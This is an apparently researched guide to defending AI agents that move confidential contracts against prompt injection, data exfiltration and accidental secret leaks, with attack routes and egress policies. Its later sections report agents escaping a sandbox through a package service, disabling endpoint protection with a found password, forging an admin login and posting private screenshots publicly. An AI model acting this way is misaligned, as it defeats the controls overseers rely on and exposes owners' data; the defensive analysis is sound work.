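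Using a judge adds some delay and some false alarms. Anthropic's automatic approval system for Claude Code blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. At that rate, it would block about four in a thousand harmless transfers. It misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, where the agent does more than the user asked. That miss rate is for overreach, not injection, so a judge could do better or worse against a hidden instruction.

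### Separating the reader from the tools

A stronger defence is to have one agent do the reading and another use the tools. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes one such system, PFI. A trusted agent sees the user's request and can use powerful tools, while an untrusted agent with restricted permissions processes outside text. The trusted agent never sees that text and instead receives a data ID, a label that stands for the text and that it can pass to other tools.

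For one contract, this could work as follows:

1. The trusted agent asks for the names of the parties in contract 317.
2. The untrusted agent reads the contract and returns two names. It has no tool for sharing files or running commands.
3. The harness stores the names and gives the trusted agent only a data ID.
4. The trusted agent calls the cover-page tool with the number 317 and the data ID.
5. Software outside both agents checks that this use of the names is permitted, then replaces the ID with the names.

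If the contract contains an instruction to share the company's price list, the untrusted agent may try to follow it but has no way to do so, and the trusted agent never reads it.

Kim and colleagues tested PFI on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office tasks with planted attacks, and on a set of command-line tasks from AgentBench. No attacks succeeded against PFI on either. They also measured the "secure utility rate", which credits an agent for doing useful work while resisting attacks. PFI scored 55.67% on AgentDojo, compared with 27.84% for an ordinary agent, and 67.79% on the command-line tasks, compared with 2.63%.

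The improvement is large, but the rate is still only 55.67%. Since no attacks succeeded, the agent presumably failed to complete the other 44% of tasks. Some would have been too hard for the model anyway, and PFI's restrictions probably account for others. The guarantee also assumes that the tools work as intended, which Huang and colleagues found isn't always true of MCP servers.

Separation works best when the contents of a file don't determine what the agent does next. Adding a cover page is easy because the steps are the same for every contract. Filing contracts by governing law would be harder, because the destination would depend on text written by an outsider. The company could limit the untrusted agent to a short list of approved folders, but instructions hidden in a contract could still make it pick the wrong one.

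The main agent should treat the untrusted agent's output as untrusted too. Anthropic warns that a main agent may trust a helper's answer more than raw text because the answer seems to come from inside the system. If the main agent reads the party names directly, a "name" containing instructions could influence it. PFI avoids this by giving the main agent data IDs in place of the names. A simpler system should at least reject names that are too long or that don't match the company's list of business partners.

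Even this can't ensure that the names are accurate. Kim and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from "data injection", where the attacker supplies false information without any instructions. A contract with false information could make the untrusted agent return the wrong party's name, which the cover-page tool would then print.

### Rules about where information may go

Information-flow rules attach labels to data and check them whenever the data moves. A contract might be labeled confidential and its text untrusted. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with the company's rules, which could block confidential data from going anywhere outsiders can read and stop untrusted text from determining who receives a file. Microsoft's FIDES takes this approach, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as preventing indirect prompt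 injection deterministically, meaning that it doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

If the labels are correct and the software checks every route, a forbidden transfer can't happen, even if an attacker has completely fooled the model. The rules would have stopped Alice's agent from sharing her confidential files with Bob.

Labels that mark data as untrusted spread from a language model's input to its output. In an ordinary program, a developer can trace which input affected which output, but everything in a language model's context window can influence its output, as Kim and colleagues point out. After the model reads one untrusted contract, the safe assumption is that everything it writes in that session is untrusted too. A shell makes this worse because a command can combine several files, and the harness may not know which of them affected the result. Strict rules would then block much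 of the agent's legitimate work, and users would ask for exceptions.

The contracts job needs an exception from the start. The deal folder may have members from outside the company, so a rule against sending confidential data to outsiders would block every finished contract. The exception would have to cover only the transfer of the 500 listed contracts to that folder. Like a credential broker's rules, it could still let a clause from one contract end up on another's cover page.

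The company can prevent that by giving the reading agent one contract at a time, with a fresh context window and no tools. A contract is about 30,000 tokens, so it fits easily. The agent returns two names, ordinary software checks them against the list of business partners, and the cover-page program puts them on the cover page. If all 500 contracts contained planted instructions and each had an independent 0.2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would still be 63%. But each success would put a wrong name on one cover page, and the attacker wouldn't receive any files.

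## Restricting where the agent can connect

An agent that only reads contracts can work without a network connection, but one that edits them through signed URLs has to reach the storage service. While it has network access, a planted instruction can make it send data to any other address the machine can reach. The company can prevent most of the easy ways of sending data out by blocking all outbound connections except those the job needs. But permission to reach a service usually covers every customer's account on it, so the agent could still send data to an attacker's account there.

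### What open egress permits

An agent with unrestricted outbound access can send a file to any internet address with one command. Writing about OpenAI's Codex in June 2025, Willison describes a bug report that asks the agent to run a short script and report the result. The script posts the latest change in the company's code to an outside website. A contract could contain a similar request. NVIDIA says attackers often want SSH keys, which let a user log in to other machines, so one stolen key file can give an attacker access to several systems.

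Open egress also lets an attacker control the agent's machine remotely. A reverse shell is an outbound connection, so a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic doesn't stop it. The attacker's traffic then comes from the company's own addresses, so a storage rule that accepts requests only from the company's network would accept it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes criminals who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's addresses.

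An open connection can also let in harmful software. If the agent has no PDF program, it may install one from a public registry. According to SiliconANGLE, a criminal group that Google tracks has compromised software on PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript packages, and has published altered copies of MCP servers. Its malware hides files in folders such as `.claude`, where AI coding tools keep their settings. Installing a vetted PDF program in advance avoids this risk during the run.

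### Blocking everything by default

Under default-deny egress, the machine can connect only to destinations on an allowlist. The company has to enforce the list outside the sandbox, where the agent's commands can't change it. Anthropic's Claude Code does this with a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards network requests only to approved domains.

A firewall has to block every route except the one through the proxy, because a program can ignore the proxy address in the `HTTP_PROXY` environment variable and connect directly. There may also be more than one route to cover. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* explains that Claude Code has independent proxy settings for its own traffic and for the commands it runs.

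The software that enforces these restrictions can have flaws. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* mentions two vulnerabilities, since fixed, in Claude Code's network sandbox that could have let attackers bypass its restrictions. OpenAI now puts two independent layers of network control around its riskiest research workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure, so a flaw in one layer doesn't open the other.

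#### Looking up names

Before a program connects to a name such as `box.com`, it usually looks up its numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). This lookup can carry data out even if the firewall blocks the connection that follows. The owner of a domain receives queries for names under it, so a program can send the owner a secret by including it in the name it looks up. A name can have at most 253 characters, so one lookup can carry a short access token, but a 2 MB contract would need more than 10,000 lookups.

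NVIDIA recommends limiting DNS lookups to designated, trusted servers. This makes lookups easier to monitor, but a trusted server will still forward queries for names that aren't on the allowlist unless it's set to refuse them. Giving the sandbox no DNS access is simpler. Programs can send the name to the proxy, which checks it against the allowlist before looking up the address. The proxy should also refuse an approved name that resolves to an address inside the company's own network, unless the job needs it.

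#### What the proxy can read

Encryption limits what an ordinary proxy can check. To reach a secure website, curl requests a tunnel to a host name from the proxy, then sends encrypted data through the tunnel. The proxy can record the host name, the time and the amount of data. It can't read the path, the access token or the method, which shows whether a request is a download or an upload. On some shared hosting networks, a program can open a tunnel to one site and then request a different site through it.

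*Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a "limited" mode that permits only HTTP methods meant for reading. This mode turns off SOCKS5, a general-purpose proxy protocol, because the proxy can't check whether an encrypted request only reads data. To apply rules about methods or paths, a proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which brings the certificate and access risks described earlier for credential brokers.

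#### Who can change the list

As with its other settings, the agent must not be able to change the allowlist, so only an administrator should edit it. NVIDIA also advises against saving a user's approval of an exception. Suppose the analyst approves a connection to a file-sharing site so that the agent can fetch a template. If the harness saves that approval, an instruction hidden in a later contract can make the agent send files to the same site without new approval.

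Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each new domain. Administrators can turn off these prompts with the `allowManagedDomainsOnly` setting, which suits the contracts job because the analyst has no reason to approve new domains halfway through.

### An allowlist approves a service, not an account

An allowlist entry for `github.com` covers everyone's repositories on GitHub. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, exploited this in a test of a company's internal AI assistant, which managed code repositories. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* reports that the testers convinced the assistant it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for an outside GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant uploaded sensitive internal repositories to it, and the network controls permitted the upload because the company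 had approved GitHub.

This was a single assessment, and another model might have refused, but the network rule would not have stopped any model that complied. A legitimate upload to GitHub goes to the same host name as the testers' upload, and the two differ only in the path and the access token, which an ordinary proxy can't read. PromptArmor's Cowork demonstration relied on the same gap, with Anthropic's file service as the approved destination.

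The domains that Box asks its customers to permit probably have this weakness too. Some harnesses need an allowlist entry before signed URLs will work, and Box suggests three:

- `upload.*.box.com`
- `*.boxcloud.com`
- `*.box.com`

The asterisks are wildcards. Box uses them because the exact names depend on a customer's Box Zone, the region where the customer stores its files. The patterns don't identify a customer, so they presumably match the addresses that every Box customer uses. If they do, an attacker could open a Box account and hide a credential for it in a contract, with an instruction to upload files to that account, and the upload would go to an approved domain.

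This is an inference from the domain list, and Box doesn't describe such an attack. A fifteen-minute link planted a week earlier would have expired, so the attacker would need a longer-lived credential or a shared file they could keep updating, as Bob did in Box's example.

The safeguards in Box's announcement, such as the audit log, cover the customer's own account. The announcement doesn't mention a setting that limits transfers to that account. An upload to an attacker's account would presumably appear in the attacker's log, not the company's. A company should ask Box whether it offers such a setting before adding the three wildcards.

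### When an approved destination becomes the way out

The model provider's address is hard to remove from an allowlist because the harness has to send the context window there. In a lab test, the security company Darktrace used this address to take a 1 GB file out of a simulated corporate network. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* reports that the researchers sent Claude Code instructions through Anthropic's platform and received the file through Anthropic's file service. All the traffic went to the address that Claude Code normally contacts.

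The attacker in Darktrace's test had already taken over a developer's machine, stolen Claude credentials from it and started the agent with its approval prompts turned off. That is much more access than an attacker gets by hiding a sentence in a contract. The method didn't depend on a flaw in Anthropic's platform, and Darktrace hasn't seen anyone use it in a real attack. Darktrace's AI chief told Help Net Security that OpenAI has an equivalent file-upload service, but Darktrace has tested only Anthropic's.

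When an agent moves files, its harness needs to connect to the model provider, but its shell doesn't. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, each can have its own allowlist, and the shell's can omit the provider. Some products don't allow this separation. Superconductor, a platform for coding agents, for example, always lets each agent reach its own provider, whatever access mode the customer chooses.

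#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet from an environment with no direct access to it (OpenAI, 2026), then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The environment did let the agents reach Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages and had its own internet connection for fetching them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to make it send requests on their behalf. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, has fixed the flaw that OpenAI reported, according to Fortune (2026).

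GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes that if an agent can take over a destination on its allowlist, it can also reach whatever that destination can reach. An internal package service or document converter may therefore give the sandbox a route to the internet. GitLab recommends blocking administrative functions that ordinary clients never use and limiting the service's outbound connections. For example, a service that supplies Python packages should be able to reach the Python registry and little else.

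The agents also left notes for one another on Artifactory, at first without exploiting a flaw. They could do this because their shared credential for downloading packages let them write files too. A company should therefore check whether the agent can write to each approved destination, and who can read what it writes.

These tests were very different from adding cover pages. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, with its production safeguards turned off. An internal research model caused most of the problems. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of the baseline.

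Two months earlier, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to get access through Artifactory and failed. An expired link could leave the contracts agent in a similar position. It should be instructed to stop and report any file it can't get, and the network rules should still restrict its connections if it ignores that instruction.

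### Narrowing an approved destination

Listing exact host names is the easiest improvement on wildcards. In Docker's sandboxes for agents, according to its *Policies*, a rule for `example.com` doesn't match its subdomains, and a rule for `*.example.com` matches only the subdomains. For Box, an administrator could run a few test transfers, record the host names in the links and permit only those. If Box changes a name, the job will stop working, which is inconvenient but safe.

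Exact host names in an allowlist help most when they identify the customer. Amazon S3 can put the bucket name in the host name, and Azure uses the storage account name, so an exact entry can exclude an attacker's storage. If Box's transfer hosts serve all its customers, exact names block unrelated Box services but still let the agent reach an attacker's Box account.

Restricting HTTP methods can stop many uploads. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting for Codex's cloud version that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods for fetching data or information about it. This would block an upload like the one in Mandiant's test. But a GET request can still carry a short secret in its address, and the contracts job eventually has to upload its results. Allowing uploads to only one path is narrower, but Box's upload addresses contain a session identifier that changes each time,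 so a fixed rule that allows the company's sessions would also allow an attacker's.

Tenant restrictions limit which accounts an agent can use on a shared cloud service, where each customer has a separate area called a tenant. Microsoft lets a company's proxy add a list of permitted tenants to each sign-in request, and then refuses sign-ins to any other tenant. GitHub offers a similar control to some enterprise customers, which could close the gap that Mandiant used. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to add the list, and the service has to support the restriction. A check made only at sign-in also can't block a signed URL, which works without a sign-in.

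On Amazon's cloud, a company can set up a storage perimeter by sending its S3 traffic through a private endpoint with a policy that blocks any storage outside the company's organisation. The policy is based on who owns the storage, so it blocks an attacker's bucket even if the agent has a valid signed URL for it. The policy affects only traffic through the endpoint, so the company also has to close the public route to S3. If a client or law firm owns the deal folder, the policy needs an exception for it.

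If the storage service offers neither control, the company can build a transfer gateway, which is a credential broker that also carries out the transfer. Only the gateway connects to the storage service. The agent gives the gateway a contract number and a finished file. The gateway requests the link under the company's identity, uploads the file and returns the result. The sandbox needs no internet connection, and a planted credential is useless because the gateway never accepts credentials from the agent.

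Formal describes a related arrangement for requests to the model provider. The agent holds a dummy key, and a proxy replaces it with the real one in outgoing requests. If the proxy overwrites every key, an attacker's key is useless too, because the request goes to the company's account whichever key the agent used.

Like any credential broker, a gateway can't stop a tricked agent from misusing a transfer the rules allow. It's also a reachable service with its own connection, so GitLab's advice applies to it.

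#### Limits on volume

Volume limits reduce the damage when every other rule permits a transfer. The 500 finished contracts total slightly more than 1 GB, about the size of the file in Darktrace's test. A limit of 1.2 GB for the whole job would leave room to steal almost 100 contracts without interrupting the work. A limit of 220 MB for each batch of 100 contracts would leave room for fewer than ten extra contracts per batch. Counting files is stricter, because a batch of 100 contracts needs exactly 100 successful uploads.

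A cap on requests also catches an agent that gets stuck. Help Net Security describes an accounting agent that made more than 15,000 calls in less than an hour and ran up about $50,000 in charges. But no volume limit will catch the theft of a single access token, which may be only a hundred characters long.

Monitoring can detect unusual sequences of actions as well as large amounts of data. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) suggests an alert when an agent reads a database and then immediately contacts an outside service. The contracts job does something similar 500 times, so a useful alert would also have to depend on which file the agent read and where it sent the next request.

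### A network policy for the 500 contracts

This sample policy assumes that the agent edits the contracts with a shell in a disposable sandbox and uses Box's signed URLs. The harness runs outside the sandbox, and all the sandbox's traffic goes through a company proxy that can decrypt it. Each batch contains 100 contracts.

| Rule for the sandbox | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Refuse every connection that no other rule permits, including connections to the company's internal network and the cloud provider's credential service | Uploads to an attacker's server, reverse shells and attacks on internal systems |
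| Provide no DNS access; let the proxy look up approved names | Secrets leaving in DNS lookups |
| Permit GET requests to the exact Box download host, but only for links that Box's MCP server issued during this run | Downloads of harmful files from an attacker's Box account |
| Permit uploads to the exact Box upload host, but only with an upload token issued during this run | Uploads to an attacker's Box account |
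| Check each redirect against the same rules | An approved server sending curl to an unapproved address |
| Permit no package registries or package services; install the PDF program in advance | Poisoned software, and escape through a package service |
| Block the model provider's address | Theft through the provider's file service |
| Stop after 100 successful downloads, 100 successful uploads or 220 MB in either direction | Bulk theft and runaway loops |
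| Let only an administrator change these rules, from outside the sandbox | A tricked agent or a hurried analyst adding a destination |
| Send an alert for every refused connection | Repeated attempts going unnoticed |

A policy based on host names alone would still permit uploads to any account on the same Box hosts. The two rules that check links and upload tokens prevent this, but an ordinary proxy has no record of which links Box has issued, so the harness would have to pass it each new link and token. A company that can't build this should use a transfer gateway or the single-purpose program described earlier.

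Alerts should be fairly rare, because an agent with the right software and valid links doesn't need to try other addresses. A refused connection may only mean that the PDF program checked for an update, but it could also be the first sign of a planted instruction, so someone has to be willing to stop the job. In June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious network scanning by agents in the test environment, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

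This policy doesn't cover the agent's other tools. Cassidy, which sells a platform for building agents, warns that its sandbox's network settings don't control web search, web fetching or MCP connectors. The company moving the files therefore has to turn off web tools and Box's sharing tools separately. It also has to control who can read the agent's replies, since the agent can reveal secrets in the chat.

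### Default settings in current products

Most major agent products now restrict network access by default, but the defaults differ. GitHub (2025) supplies a recommended allowlist for Copilot's coding agent and lets customers turn the firewall off. Agentic Workflows, a separate GitHub product, allows access to basic infrastructure sites by default (GitHub, *Network Permissions*).

| Product | Default network access | What to check | Source |
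|---|---|---|---|
| Codex app, command-line program and editor extension | Off in the default workspace mode | Whether anyone has enabled it in the settings file | OpenAI |
| Codex cloud | Off, as of June 2025 | Which preset list and methods apply once it's on | Willison |
| Claude apps | Restricted; Box's domains need adding | Whether package registries are also open | Box |
| Claude Code with its sandbox on | Approved domains only, with a prompt for new ones | Whether users can approve domains themselves | Anthropic |
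| Claude Science | A built-in allowlist | Each member manages the list on their own computer by default | Anthropic |
| Copilot coding agent | A firewall with a recommended allowlist | Whether anyone has disabled the firewall | GitHub |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Basic infrastructure, including common package mirrors | Which extra domains each workflow adds | GitHub |
| Docker Sandboxes | Depends on the chosen policy | "Balanced" includes code hosts and model providers; "Locked Down" permits nothing at first | Docker |

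Many of these defaults suit programmers, who need package registries and code hosts. The contracts job needs neither, and a list that includes GitHub leaves open the route Mandiant's testers used. The company should start from an empty list, such as Docker's "Locked Down" policy or the "None" preset in Codex cloud, and add only the storage hosts.

Setting the list of approved addresses in one product may not restrict another, even from the same vendor. PromptArmor shows that Claude's chat product, the local version of Claude Code and its cloud version each have their own network settings, as do the local and cloud versions of Codex. An administrator who restricts Claude's chat product could therefore leave Claude Code on the analyst's laptop much less restricted. The simplest check is to send a harmless request to an unapproved address from each product and confirm that it fails.

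## Preventing leaks that need no attacker

Network rules can confine the agent to the storage service, but they must permit uploads to the deal folder because the finished contracts go there. If one of those files contains a password, a routine upload exposes it to everyone who can open the folder. Nobody has to plant an instruction or steal a token, so a prompt injection filter won't detect the leak.

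Contracts probably contain fewer passwords than software projects, though some include bank details or a login for a shared document site. The agent's working folder may be a bigger risk. By the end of a batch, it can contain scripts, logs and saved commands with access tokens in them, and an agent told to upload "everything in the folder" will upload those too.

### How often agents copy secrets during ordinary work

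Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MCPHunt*, measured how often such leaks happen. They planted fake credentials, which they call canaries, in files, databases and web pages, then gave agents routine office and programming tasks. The agents could use eight MCP servers, including ones for files, a database, a browser and a shell. Every server was trustworthy and nobody attacked the agents.

The researchers knew the exact value of each canary, so software could search for it in the agent's tool calls. A run generally counted as a leak if the agent read a canary in one place and wrote it somewhere else, for example by copying it from a web page into a local file. Five models worked through 147 tasks in several versions of the workspace, for a total of 3,615 runs. Just over half of these used the main sets of realistic canaries, and the rest were controls. In one control, GPT-5.4 repeated 108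 tasks with different fake values and leaked in 20.4% of runs, compared with 25.9% before, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some tasks require copying a secret. An agent told to "Copy everything to project_beta/" would be disobeying if it left out the passwords. A handover document, however, can explain a system without including its passwords. Li and colleagues labelled every task as one kind or the other before the first run. Two outsiders later labelled the 147 tasks separately and agreed with each other on 138.

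In this table, the needless rate covers only the runs where the task didn't demand a copy of the secret.

| Model | Runs that copied a canary | Needless rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3% | 13.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 36.4% | 27.1% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.8% | 36.5% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.2% | 41.3% | 92.2% |

MiniMax-M2.7 completed the most tasks and also leaked the most, so a company can't assume that the most capable model is the least likely to leak secrets.

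The percentages are approximate. Some canaries were administrators' email addresses, and a status report that repeated one counted as a leak, so the rates overstate how often the agents copied keys and passwords. But the software looked only for exact matches and would have missed a secret that an agent had encoded or paraphrased. A language model reviewed 150 runs that had passed the check and flagged 12, though none contained a complete canary. The researchers also invented all the tasks, ran each one only once per model in each version of the workspace, and didn't include a cloud storage service.

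### Why "copy everything" causes the leak

For moving files, the overall rates matter less than the route the data takes. These are GPT-5.4's results on six of the nine routes that Li and colleagues tested:

| Route | All runs with a leak | Where the task demanded a copy | Where it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| File to file | 12 of 39 | 12 of 21 | 0 of 18 |
| Web page to local file or database | 29 of 39 | 15 of 18 | 14 of 21 |
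| Database to file | 11 of 39 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 33 |
| Settings to script | 8 of 39 | No such tasks | 8 of 39 |
| File or database to shell command | 5 of 39 | No such tasks | 5 of 39 |
| File to written document | 1 of 39 | No such tasks | 1 of 39 |

When GPT-5.4 moved material between files, all 12 leaks of secrets came from tasks that required an exact copy. The model did what the user asked, so the fault lay in the request.

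Browser exports went much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent can skip a file of passwords, whereas an administrator's web page mixes passwords with the figures the agent needs. A contract is more like the web page, because its bank details appear among ordinary clauses. The 0% result for files may therefore be too optimistic for documents like these.

The shell leaks were all unnecessary. In five runs, the agent wrote a canary into a command in tasks that required it to check a service or rehearse a deployment. The canary could then leak in the same ways as an upload token.

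MiniMax-M2.7 was less restrained with files than GPT-5.4. It carried canaries along in 30 of its 39 file-to-file runs, but only 21 of the 39 required a copy, so at least 9 of the leaks were unnecessary.

Copying files by number without opening them protects the agent from hidden instructions, but it also prevents the agent from spotting passwords and leaving them out. Other software has to inspect the files before the agent copies them.

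Agents also don't seem to take enough account of where they are sending files. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, again without an attacker. In one task, the agent had to move configuration files containing deployment tokens and SSH keys from a private code repository to a public one. Two of the three unnamed models met every criterion for doing the task correctly, and the third met 81.4% of them, but no model's runs were fully safe more than 10% of the time.

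A run had to meet every safety criterion to count as fully safe, and a language model did the scoring, so the 90% of runs that weren't fully safe may not all have published a working key. One model did much better on a different set of tasks, such as customer support, where at least 98% of its runs were fully safe. Moving configuration files may be especially hard because the files themselves contain the secrets.

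### What better instructions can fix

Li and colleagues repeated their tests on GPT-5.4 with three levels of added instructions:

| Added instructions | Needless rate | All leaks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 22.9% | 79.4% |
| A general reminder about privacy | 8.1% | 16.8% | 79.3% |
| Rules naming the kinds of value to remove | 1.4% | 4.7% | 79.0% |
| An explanation of the boundaries, with examples of safe output | 0.3% | 2.3% | 80.5% |

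Detailed instructions take almost no effort to add, so the company should use them, though they work less well on some models. In a smaller set of runs, they cut the rate of all leaks from 47.2% to 12.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 50.9% to 26.9% for MiniMax-M2.7.

Instructions help with needless copies because the agent can follow the privacy rule and still do what the user asked, for example by leaving a password out of a status report. When the user asks for an exact copy, the agent has to break one instruction or the other. The published totals imply that GPT-5.4's leaks on these tasks fell from 48 to 8 with the most detailed instructions, so the agent apparently followed the privacy rule most of the time, and those users presumably didn't get the exact copy they had asked for.

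The completion rate doesn't measure whether the copies were faithful to the originals, because the test checked only that the output existed. For example, a project copied without its passwords may not start. File-to-file copying also improved the least, from 10 leaks in 39 runs to 6. When the request calls for a copy, the remedy is to change the request or remove the secret from the source before the agent starts.

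### Tracking a secret from reading to writing

Taint tracking marks a sensitive value when a program reads it and checks for that value whenever the program writes something. It is similar to information-flow rules, but it can follow a single password instead of a whole document. An agent's harness can record each secret that a tool returns and block any later tool call that contains it, so the protection doesn't depend on the model following a rule.

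Li and colleagues tested such a guard on browser exports, the leakiest route, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In 39 pairs of runs with identical prompts, leaks occurred in 31 runs (79.5%) without the guard and 20 (51.3%) with it. The guard blocked 49 attempted writes, and the agent completed about as many tasks as without it.

That is a real improvement, but more than half of the guarded runs still leaked. One reason may be that the guard didn't watch every source. In an earlier, less controlled comparison, some canaries arrived through a web-fetching tool, and the guard hadn't marked them. Li and colleagues have also withdrawn a claim that the guard reduced unsafe writes to zero for four of the five models, because they couldn't find data that reproduced it.

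The pilot tested only one model and one route, so its results justify trying a guard but not depending on it. A company's harness would also have to recognise real secrets without a list of them made in advance. If the agent copies a file with a shell command, the harness can check only the command, not the file's contents, so it may not detect a secret in the file.

### Reading a whole file for one value

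An agent can also leak a secret just by reading it, because whatever it reads goes to the model provider with the rest of the context window, unless the company runs the model itself.

In November 2026, the network security company NordLayer described a leak that involved no attacker. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, an engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file that held the access token it needed, along with production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an outside model service.

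The file was missing from a fresh copy of the project. The assistant then printed all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. It later reported that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

NordLayer, the only source for this account, found the incident with its own monitoring product, AI Scout, so it has a commercial reason to publicise the story. TechRadar doesn't name the company or the assistant, and the account doesn't mention anyone misusing the secrets. The account is still easy to believe, because the assistant did roughly what the project's instructions told it to do. Keeping the one token in a separate file would have prevented most of the exposure, and a credential broker would have removed any need for the assistant to read it.

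### Agents that work around a refusal

That assistant carried on despite the missing file, and other agents have gone further when something blocked them. Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, built a simulated company called MegaCorp in which agents did routine work. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, describes an agent that downloaded files to a backup server at employees' request. The server's endpoint protection, security software that blocks malware on a machine, stopped one of the downloads.

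The agent tried to switch the protection off but didn't have permission. It then looked through its tools and found an administrator's password in a script unrelated to downloads. It used the password to disable the protection and finished the download, which was malware.

The setup encouraged this persistence. The agent's standing instructions described the downloads as "highly urgent and important" and included the line "Don't accept errors for any reason". The agent could run any command in PowerShell, a Windows shell, and the password was in the same folder as the tools it had been told to use. Irregular argues that developers commonly write prompts like this to improve performance.

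Irregular doesn't give a success rate. It says this happened in "one of the cases" and that the agent was very likely to refuse once the protection blocked the file. The experiment did include an attacker, a simulated intruder, but the intruder only asked the agent to download a file, and the agent chose to disable the protection. The report doesn't name the models, though the Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'* says they came from Google, X, OpenAI and Anthropic.

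A second MegaCorp experiment involved no attacker. A user asked when the chief executive would step down, and the answer was in a document that only administrators could open. One agent reported that it couldn't get access. The agent supervising it had instructions not to take no for an answer and kept pressing, until the first agent forged an administrator's login, fetched the document, and the user received the restricted information. Irregular doesn't report how often this happened either.

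Something similar has happened in real companies without any hacking. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes research by the security company Glow Labs. Developers had asked coding agents to show that a change to a screen worked. GitHub accepts image attachments for code reviews only through a browser, but the agents worked from the command line, so some of them posted the screenshots in public repositories instead. Some of the screenshots showed customers' billing records.

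Glow Labs found more than 13,000 of these images from over 300 organisations. When it recreated the situation with Claude Code and Opus 5, the agent created a public repository for its screenshots. At one software company, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill within a week, which made the workaround routine. These figures come from a single vendor, but so many images are unlikely to be isolated mistakes.

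People can suggest the workaround too. In a second NordLayer incident, a company's MCP connection didn't let an assistant open certain internal pages. An employee asked whether a new access token would provide another way to open them, and the assistant confirmed that it did.

### Files lost during a move

An agent can also destroy files without exposing them to anyone. In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. He reported that the command to create the folder failed and the agent carried on as if it had worked (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1178*). On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. According to an account in the same database, each file therefore took the same name and overwrote the one before, until only the last was left. The agent couldn't recover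 the others. If this happened to the 500 contracts, 499 would be lost.

### A safer procedure for the 500 contracts

Most of these failures began before the agent made a bad choice. The request was too broad, a secret was stored next to the material the agent needed, or the agent had no approved way to finish the task. The company can deal with many of these problems before the transfer starts.

#### Scan and classify the files first

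The company should search the contracts for sensitive content before the agent receives the list of file numbers, using ordinary software outside the agent's control. The software can look for passwords, access keys and bank details, and check any confidentiality labels. Scanned paper contracts need text recognition first, because page images contain no searchable text. A person should review any file with a match and decide whether it belongs in the deal folder.

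Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* describes a study by the security company Apiiro, which found 2,539 secrets in public copies of Claude Code's settings files. When a developer approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the whole command, including any password in it. Common scanners search for the standard formats of access keys, so they often miss an ordinary password or a bearer token inside a command.

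An upload token saved this way would soon expire, but the agent could also save a credential that lasts for months. The company should therefore exclude the agent's settings, scripts and logs from the transfer instead of relying on a scanner to find credentials in them.

The scan also has to cover earlier versions if the move includes them. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes a test in which GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated code repository. An agent with no special scanning tool found eight of them in every run in which it investigated, including one that had been deleted but remained in the repository's history. This is another vendor's test, since GitGuardian works on leaked secrets. But attackers already use such agents. In a case Microsoft disclosed, an agent found a leaked secret on GitHub and was taking data from a company's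 cloud vault five minutes after it began searching.

#### Leave the secrets out

The fixed list of 500 contracts also helps prevent these leaks if the upload tool accepts only the finished version of each contract. The agent then can't upload a stray log or settings file, even if it takes an instruction to "copy everything" literally.

If a contract contains a login, the login's owner should change the password before the contract is moved. If it contains bank details that the other side shouldn't see, a person can prepare a redacted copy and label it as redacted, so that nobody mistakes it for the signed original. If a secret has already reached the wrong place, the company has to replace the secret even if it deletes the copy, because older versions and backups may still contain it.

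#### Check who can open the destination

A copied file usually takes on the permissions of its new folder, so someone who couldn't open the original may be able to open the copy. Because the agent can open both, its own access doesn't reveal the difference.

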